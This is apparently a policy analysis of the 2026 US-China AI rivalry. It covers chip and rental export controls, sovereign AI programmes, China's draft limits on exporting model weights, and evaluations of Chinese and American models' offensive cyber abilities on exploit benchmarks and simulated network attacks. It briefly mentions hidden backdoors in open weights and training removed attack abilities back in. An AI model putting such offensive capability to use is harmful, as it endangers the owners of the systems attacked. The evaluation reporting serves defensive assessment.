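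The rental rule had faster effects, with suppliers and customers changing their plans before BIS punished anyone. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

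The effect on models is less clear. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't explain much of the delay so far, since it took effect only on 19 November and operators with existing customers have until 17 February to get a licence. Ordinary problems in training such a large model could explain some of it. Z.ai was still making progress, and on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on a much smaller existing model.

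Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. If it loses all access to overseas chips, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Reuters got this internal forecast from an anonymous source, and the rule may not cut Moonshot off completely.

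The effects of the two restrictions will be easier to separate in 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage that improves a model between flagship releases. Restrictions on rented chips mostly affect pretraining, the much larger job of building a new base model. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. If the rental rule is working, their new base models should arrive unusually late compared with DeepSeek's. If the safeguards matter more, smaller updates should slow down at every company that relied on distillation, including those with plenty of chips. With so few companies, one failed training run could distort the comparison.

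Chinese developers are also adapting. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models, looked for computing power in Europe, and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The European search may not help much, because the rental rule applies worldwide. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. A few delayed models would confirm only the near-term prediction.

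### Chokepoints and the search for a way out

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general problem in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as international payments tend to run through a few central hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect". But using this power gives other countries a reason to avoid the hub or build their own.

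Hosted AI models fit the description well because the developer can see customers' requests and close their accounts, as the June 2026 directive showed. How fast others can leave depends on what they need to replace. A company can switch to an open-weight model in weeks, while a country that wants its own advanced chip industry may need decades. Three earlier cases show how much this difference matters.

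In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export mass-market software only with weak keys, often 40 bits long, while foreign companies sold stronger products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products made abroad. The Clinton administration lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, partly because they were hurting American companies without keeping strong encryption from foreigners.

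Anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, as with encryption software. But a small team could write a good encryption program from published mathematics and run it on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips. The encryption precedent supports the claim that Washington cannot take back a published model, but it is much weaker evidence that other countries will be able to build the next one.

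The satellite navigation system GPS is a chokepoint that other states have left slowly. The US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. Even after the signal improved, Europeans worried about depending on a service that another government could withdraw, and the European Union committed to a rival system, Galileo, in 2002. China built its own system, BeiDou. The withdrawal of the June directive may likewise do little to reassure foreign governments.

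Galileo began offering services only in 2016. A state could wait that long because a navigation system remains useful even if a rival's becomes slightly more accurate. An AI programme that took 14 years to match today's frontier would produce a badly outdated model. The GPS case shows that states will pay for independence, but not that they can catch up with a technology that improves every few months.

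The best precedent for a lasting lead is COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Soviet Union copied IBM's mainframe computers and stayed well behind in computing. But in the 1980s two companies in allied countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, broke the rules by supplying equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

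Unlike the Soviet Union, China has a large, competitive electronics industry and customers around the world. It also has more ways around the controls. Chinese companies can rent American hardware in places like Singapore, which Soviet engineers could not do. The Soviet computer industry also had serious problems of its own, so COCOM was not the only reason it lagged. The Soviet case suggests that hardware controls can help preserve a lead when allies cooperate, but the same controls might be considerably less effective against China.

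### The case for a lasting lead

Computing power is the strongest reason to expect the American lead to last. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the United States has most of it. Chips are also scarce worldwide, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it doesn't sell to China. Its interim chief executive said the rental rule would not reduce revenue, but the investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre sales, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia is right, the government can enforce the controls at little cost to American business while the shortage lasts.

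In May 2026, Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped most smuggling, rental and distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington has left those gaps open or loosened the controls, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across much of the developing world. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

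The only major difference between the scenarios is what policymakers do in 2026 and after, so even Anthropic's case for a large lead implies that American control is contingent. But Anthropic also thinks a lead, once established, would reinforce itself. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and as AI models do more of the research, the company with the best models and the most chips improves even faster.

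A lead that long is hard to get from chips alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a lead of 11 months, even with no distillation. A 24-month lead would need a 169-fold advantage. The same advantage would give a longer lead if progress were slower, but Anthropic expects progress to accelerate. Most of its range therefore depends on American companies having better methods that Chinese companies can't quickly copy.

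AI-assisted research could provide such an advantage, but acceleration alone would not lengthen the lag. Suppose three improvements take the American leader six months, three months and six weeks, because each better model speeds up the next round of research. A Chinese company that starts six months later and improves at the same pace would reach each capability six months after the leader. But it would still be working on its first improvement when the leader finished its third, so the same lag would represent a much larger gap in capability.

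The lag grows if fewer chips slow the follower at each stage. If every improvement took the Chinese company two months longer than the American one, six improvements would add a year to the lag. Anthropic's argument depends mainly on this effect. The follower might lose less time, since it can learn from published research and from what the leader's products do. The leader could limit what the follower learns by keeping its best models for its own research, but it would lose the revenue from selling them.

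### Rhodium Group's criticism

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, disputes that the United States can "lock in" its advantage with chips, cloud computing and frontier models. It argues that American policymakers focus on the areas where their country is strongest. China controls much of the supply of critical minerals, magnets and batteries, which robots and other devices need. China is also trying to spread cheap, near-frontier models through its own industries and abroad, where it can win customers without having the best model.

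China can use its control of these materials to retaliate, and after the November rule its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Such threats could make Washington loosen its controls even while China still cannot make good chips. Rhodium Group doubts that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology. Seeing a service withdrawn in June would make them more reluctant. But Rhodium Group adds that China also depends on foreign markets and would suffer if they closed.

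Anthropic's paper answers part of this. It describes competition with China as a contest without a finish line, and treats domestic use of AI and worldwide sales as fronts separate from model capability. It also responds to the worry that controls push China towards self-sufficiency, arguing that Beijing was already spending enormous sums on chips before the controls began and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s supports the claim that it wants self-sufficiency with or without controls, but also suggests that Chinese chipmakers will have customers while they improve.

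Rhodium Group accepts that controls hold down China's computing power, and that tighter American policy could curb smuggling, rental and distillation. It also expected China to have a model as capable as Mythos "within months". Anthropic's best case is a lead of one to two years, which would delay rivals from matching each new American model but would not prevent them from doing so. Rhodium Group advises using the American advantage to build a coalition with enough customers and factories to match China's, since no single Western country has both.

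## What multipolar diffusion would mean and who would hold the capability

A coalition of the kind Rhodium Group recommends would bring together countries with different kinds of access to AI. A few have companies that train large models. In others, a ministry or a bank runs downloaded weights on its own machines. Nearly everywhere, people use services such as ChatGPT that a foreign company runs on its own servers. Writers call all three kinds of access "diffusion", but a supplier that becomes hostile would affect a country differently depending on which kind it has.

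| What a country can do | Who can do it in late 2026 | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Train near-frontier models | Companies in the United States and China | Governments that control chips and chipmaking machines, over several years |
| Run near-frontier weights at home | Anyone with the files and enough chips | Nobody, for weights already downloaded and chips already installed |
| Use a foreign service | Most of the world | The developer or its government, within hours |

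Training could therefore remain a duopoly even if every government ran its own near-frontier model. Diffusion would not be multipolar if two countries sold services to everyone else. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most of the money governments have announced is for training, although most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure come from running models.

### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

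Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026). At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter they would take up 1.4 terabytes, but some of the numbers need more than four bits. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters to produce each token, but the set changes from token to token, so the whole model has to fit in the chips' fast memory.

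An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20 H100s. In practice the model needs 32, because the software has to divide it evenly between the chips, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack's account of its own test. Hyperstack's price for the 32 chips was $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Newer chips have more memory, and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends using eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs.

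Those numbers are for a single copy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, and a government's needs depend mostly on how its staff use the model. Suppose an eight-chip machine can generate 2,000 tokens a second across all users, and 100,000 civil servants each need 50,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The government would need about 87 machines, or 700 chips. If each civil servant instead ran software agents that generated five million tokens a day, it would need almost 70,000 chips, close to the size of a frontier training cluster. These speed and usage figures are invented, but they show why a country can easily afford to try out a near-frontier model and still be unable to rely on it for everything.

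### Weights without chips, exemptions and second suppliers

A small state that has downloaded Kimi K3 and owns 64 suitable chips can translate diplomatic cables or check sensitive code without sending anything abroad, and no foreign government can switch the model off. But to use the model across its whole economy, it would have to import more chips, most likely of American design, or rent them from a foreign cloud company. Renting would make it dependent on a foreign service again, though less so than a Claude customer, because it would have its own copy of the weights and could move it to another cloud.

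If Washington exempts an ally from its restrictions, the ally's banks and hospitals might get the world's best model on release day, but they would not hold a copy of it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different partners will get different versions of American models, some of them delayed, monitored or limited. The essay compares this to arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself. The comparison is imperfect because the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what it does and who may use it, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery. Exemptions therefore spread the use of frontier models without giving any more countries the means to refuse Washington's terms.

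A state that buys services from both powers is better protected against a quarrel with one of them. If it had a 10% chance of losing each supplier in any given year, and the two risks were unrelated, it would lose both in the same year about once in a century, but the risks are probably related. A model good enough at hacking to alarm Washington would probably alarm Beijing too once a Chinese developer had matched it, so both governments might restrict the same abilities within months of each other. The Chinese service would also be a poorer substitute for the most demanding work. For ordinary office tasks, buying from both is an inexpensive way to protect against losing one supplier.

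### What national programmes have bought

CNAS keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, which are government-backed efforts to make countries more self-reliant in AI. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one project in January 2023. Forty per cent of those countries have only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (CNAS), although the totals mix money that governments have spent with money they have only announced.

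About 90% of frontier computing power is in the United States and China, so everyone else starts far behind. The table summarises the main programmes elsewhere, using descriptions from Woodward and Rogoyski and from CNAS.

| Country | Main elements | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion investment target; four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; electricity at about twice the American price |
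| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models; plans for a five-gigawatt campus; about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since 2024 | American chips and export conditions; limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned; target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American rules on the use of the technology |
| India | 11 projects, including Sarvam's models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |
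| Japan | Domestic models and computing power as a fallback | Global supply chains |
| South Korea | A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters trained from scratch | Nvidia chips |
| United Kingdom | Twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030; a national open-weight model due in late 2026 | Access to American frontier models |

Some of these plans are large enough for frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws up to about 180 megawatts, so Saudi Arabia's planned capacity would power about 12 such clusters and the Emirati campus about 27. Each European gigafactory would be one such cluster. But SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips, more than all the planned European gigafactories together. Developers in any of these places would also need experience, which they can't quickly buy.

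South Korea's A.X K1 shows what a serious attempt can achieve with much less compute. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it on about ten trillion tokens in 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token, so by a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), training took about 2 × 10^24 operations. ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25. That is about ten times as much, and the Chinese developers are themselves months behind the Americans.

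CNAS says that all national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. They can still be adequate substitutes for particular tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

Most projects of every kind involve foreign suppliers. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS counted for this purpose disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those have an American partner, so American companies take part in about half of the projects counted. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably enough to run a few hundred copies of Kimi K3. The data stays in the emirate, but the cloud's operator, Oracle, is an American company and has to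 obey American law.

National models also tend to be built on someone else's weights. Of the 25 model projects that disclose what they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Five of those countries use Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model. Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back the weights these projects already use, but the governments building national models have no way to ensure that the next versions of Llama or Qwen will be released with their weights.

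### How allies responded to the June cut-off

Allied governments were already worried before Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June. In February, CNAS (2026) described many sovereign AI programmes as a hedge against Washington changing the rules or using technological dependence as leverage. After Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April, Germany's Bundesbank called for European access, India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank, and a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume the country would always get early access to frontier models, according to ORF Middle East.

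The June order gave those worried about US-controlled access a concrete example. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. European Union officials stressed digital sovereignty. An Emirati minister told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners, and that it was too early to say how the order would affect this (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*).

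However, governments did not rush to leave. In the same month, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI under Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a supply chain for AI and chips that relies less on China. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". CNAS counted 51 projects launched by governments in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, but its count stops in June, so it can't yet show whether the order made governments build more.

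Most allies can realistically bargain for American access, prepare a fallback, or do both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guarantees like those states negotiate for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions and advance consultation. The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage because American developers need chips that Taiwan makes on Dutch machines. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use suppliers from both producer states, store an open model's weights on their own premises, and practise switching to it. In a June 2026 presidential memorandum, the US government told its own national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

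A government can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission but usually can't see the training data, so it can't easily rule out hidden backdoors or deliberate bias. ORF Middle East calls this a choice between two kinds of dependency. A government may also come to depend on the hardware. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China often supplies the accompanying infrastructure at little or no cost, and a country that accepts it may find the hardware much harder to replace than the model.

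### Beijing's draft export controls

A dependent state can download Chinese models only if Chinese companies choose to publish them and Beijing lets them. ChinaTalk describes openness as a strategy for developers behind the frontier, who gave up revenue to win trust and users abroad. Beijing has approved so far. The Wire China reports that on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source but also warned about how AI was advancing.

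On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 items to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The proposal would prohibit the export of six of the 23 AI items and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited items include AI tools for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China calls "core data". Tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they met certain benchmarks.

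The licence requirement for large models matters most for diffusion. It covers a model's "core technology", including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the global top ten when the developer wants to export it.

No Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, and the largest training runs would have to grow about fivefold to do so. The parameter limit therefore matters more for now. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 exceed it. A developer could stay under the limit by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion parameters, but the model might still meet the third condition, which is very broad. The ministries name no ranking body, and a high ranking for safety,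 training efficiency or worldwide usage could be enough.

Technology already in the public domain, including published weights, is exempt. The rule is less clear on whether a company needs permission to publish a new model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ministries offer an "automatic authorization" procedure for cases that include open-sourced technologies. That procedure would be hard to explain if publication never needed permission. A developer might therefore have to apply before releasing a covered model, and Beijing could approve nearly every application while keeping the power to refuse one. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule is final.

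Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API without a licence. Deploying the same model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, though The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that a Chinese provider using its own overseas data centre might get automatic approval. A bank in Mumbai could keep sending questions to Alibaba, but it would need Beijing's permission to get a private copy of a restricted model that Alibaba had not published.

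If the ministries used these powers strictly, foreigners would keep access to hosted services, which a supplier can withdraw, but would be denied model weights, which it can't take back. The draft resembles the American AI Diffusion Rule, which also controlled unpublished weights, left hosted services alone, and set the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The US government went further in June by restricting the service itself.

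The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure and keep AI "under human control". ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The size threshold fits that reading better, since a model can be very large without being dangerous. In April, Beijing had already acted to keep AI companies under its control by making Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Under the draft, a similar sale could need an export licence.

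The large-model rules were still only a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The comment period ended on 15 November, and in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, Yulchon expects the ministries to settle the final scope afterwards. But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including transfers already under way. The duty applies when a company licenses model weights to a foreign customer. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to capture open-weight releases.

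### What Chinese companies are holding back

Some developers have become more cautious without waiting for the final rules. In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after security reviews and after warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

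It is hard to know how much of this is due to Beijing. Alibaba offered some of its best models only as hosted services before the draft appeared, and a company that wants to earn more from its models has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Tencent's and Moonshot's changes fit more closely with the proposed ban on exporting attack tools. They also suggest that a developer can release a model to everyone while withholding its most sensitive abilities, at least for a while. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from the training data makes misuse harder but can't eliminate the risk. Someone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the missing abilities back in.

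Indian companies that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If China's developers stopped releasing open models, the best remaining ones would come from American companies and Mistral, whose open models were well behind China's on Epoch's index in the summer of 2026. Nvidia is working with other developers to expand access to open models, which could narrow the gap. But a country that relied on American releases would again depend on choices made in the United States.

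### The American dispute over Chinese open models

The US government may also try to limit the use of Chinese model weights. Reports in July 2026 that it was considering such limits divided the American industry. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science adviser and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It asked that American developers keep access to open models already available worldwide, and that safeguards depend on a model's abilities and use, regardless of whether its weights are public.

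Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others published a joint statement on security, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the original statement and were making the opposite case to officials that week. The companies' positions match their commercial interests fairly well. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to open models.

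The Little Tech Association's most useful distinction was between a service that a Chinese company operates and Chinese weights that an American company runs itself. Beijing could cut off the service or perhaps read what customers send to it. It can't do either with weights on an American company's servers unless it has a remote connection, although the weights could still contain a backdoor. The association accepted stricter rules for Chinese-operated systems in government and critical infrastructure, but not for weights that Americans host without continuing foreign control.

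A ban would also affect American companies much more than it would affect anyone Washington is worried about, because American start-ups would obey it while foreign intelligence agencies and criminals would keep their copies. Allies would be somewhere in between, since many of them run open models on American clouds, which Washington might ask to stop hosting Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Washington could then control a dependent state's access to both its American service and its Chinese fallback. In mid-October, Z.ai was still offering its models through Amazon's cloud, so no general ban had taken effect.

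### Many powers or two gatekeepers

Diffusion is fully multipolar for models that companies have already published. Neither Washington nor Beijing can recall Kimi K3, and running one copy costs about as much as employing a few engineers. That puts it within reach of poor states, companies and some criminal groups. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that organised crime will be a main user of frontier models, because of the infrastructure and skills required. The hardware doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle at $64 an hour, though the skills may be.

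Only American and Chinese companies are likely to train new near-frontier models in the next few years, and both governments are claiming more say over who gets them. Other states gain most from this rivalry when one country withholds a capability and the other publishes it, and they would gain little if both restricted the same capabilities.

Published weights limit how much the gatekeepers can take away. If all open releases had stopped after Kimi K3, every country could still have used a model five points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index. But if the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, the gap would be 19 points by July 2027, about as large as the gap for Mistral's best model in April 2026, and 33 points a year later. A state could slow the widening of this gap by training the model further. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without a new base model, and a country with a few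 thousand chips could attempt something similar with Kimi K3.

How much the growing gap matters depends on the use. A tax office whose staff found Kimi K3's translations adequate in 2026 can keep using the model for years, and so can anyone who found it good enough for fraud. An intelligence service defending its networks against an opponent with newer models would fall further behind every month.

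## How capable foreign models are in cyber operations

In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier on general tests, but it scored less than half as high as the leading American models on a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser. A general lag of six or seven months is therefore a poor guide to how soon people outside the United States can use AI to break into computers. Several organisations have measured cyber ability directly, and most of their estimates of the lag in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

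### What the tests measure

Most attacks use a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. After breaking into one machine, an attacker often has to move through several others to reach the data they want. Evaluators have separate tests for finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and moving between machines.

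The simplest tests are isolated tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of them, in areas such as website security, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Of the 70 it uses to compare models over time, 18 require only a technical background and 8 require more than ten years in the field.

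Exploit development tests usually start from a known vulnerability. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, it measures how much damage an AI attacker can do with a given flaw against various defences. TechInformed reports that models earn credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, which amounts to taking control of the target. A model can therefore score well above zero without taking control.

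The final stages of exploit development matter most to an attacker. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn a vulnerability into a complete, working exploit chain.

The third kind of test is a simulated attack on a whole network, which evaluators call a cyber range. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers in four separate parts of its network. The attack has 32 steps and begins with the attacker already inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, created a similar set of scenarios called *CyScenarioBench* because, in its view, isolated tasks miss how each stage of a real attack depends on the ones before it.

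### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 with older American models. On isolated tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these two results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

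American tests also show a large gap in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of security problems, against 74% for GPT-5. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than V3.1. But by July 2026, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on isolated tasks.

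DeepSeek V4-Pro did much better on isolated tasks than on the cyber ranges. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the isolated tasks, but on the range called "The Last Ones" it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. Mythos Preview finished the same range in the month V4-Pro came out. These results supply part of the comparison with Mythos that was missing in May.

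The lag AISI reports reflects past progress, and GLM-5.2 matched American models that came out before a sudden improvement in cyber ability. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 on the 32-step network

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", in a test that AISI reported in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to finish "The Last Ones" in July, about three months after the first American model.

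A first completion can be partly luck. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model that finishes only one time in 20 would have about a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). The most capable American models finished in six and seven of ten attempts, so their success was much less likely to be luck.

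Average progress also suggests a longer lag. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Opus 4.5, from late November 2025, had got about as far as GLM-5.2. If American models improved steadily from step 11 to step 28.5 over the eight months to July, the share of that period they needed to reach step 17 was:

(17 − 11) / (28.5 − 11) ≈ 0.34

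A third of eight months is a little under three months, so American models would have reached Kimi K3's level around the middle of February, five months before Kimi K3 came out. This estimate is rough, because the steps are not equally hard and American models improved in jumps. But it falls within AISI's range of four to seven months, while the three-month gap between first completions falls below it.

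Token limits can also distort such comparisons, since a model with more tokens can recover from more mistakes, but the limits here match. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 and the Claude models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI and CAISI call the same limit "standard" in reporting Kimi K3's result.

But the same number of tokens costs far less on some models than on others. AISI puts the price of a full attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts help a model that sometimes succeeds, as Kimi K3 does, much more than one that always gets stuck at the same point.

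The gap was wider on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. All of Kimi K3's score came from partial progress, and it never took full control of the target.

### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than a month after Kimi K3's weights came out, and the newer model is much better at writing exploits. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Nobody had independently verified these results when Baptista and Chen wrote about them for Reuters on 14 August.

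Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found it close to Mythos Preview at taking full control of a target. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 completed 4 of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 completed none.

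Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Its comparison shows that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took about four months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Mythos Preview was no longer the frontier in September, so the comparison doesn't establish that Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by almost 24 points at turning flaws into exploits.

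The US government's estimate for GLM-5.3 is also about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months.

Irregular found a larger gap on its simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, leading closed models had finished nine of ten and 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios were not identical, so the results are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Irregular counted a scenario if GLM-5.3 finished it even once, so the total is a poor measure of how often the model would succeed.

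| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% (Z.ai's figure) | 76.2% on average for the leading models |
| Full control of the target on ExploitBench | – | 0 of 41 tasks | 50 of 410 attempts | 20 of 41 tasks on average; Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 attempts |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | – | 28.5 |
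| Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | None | First verified success | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 |

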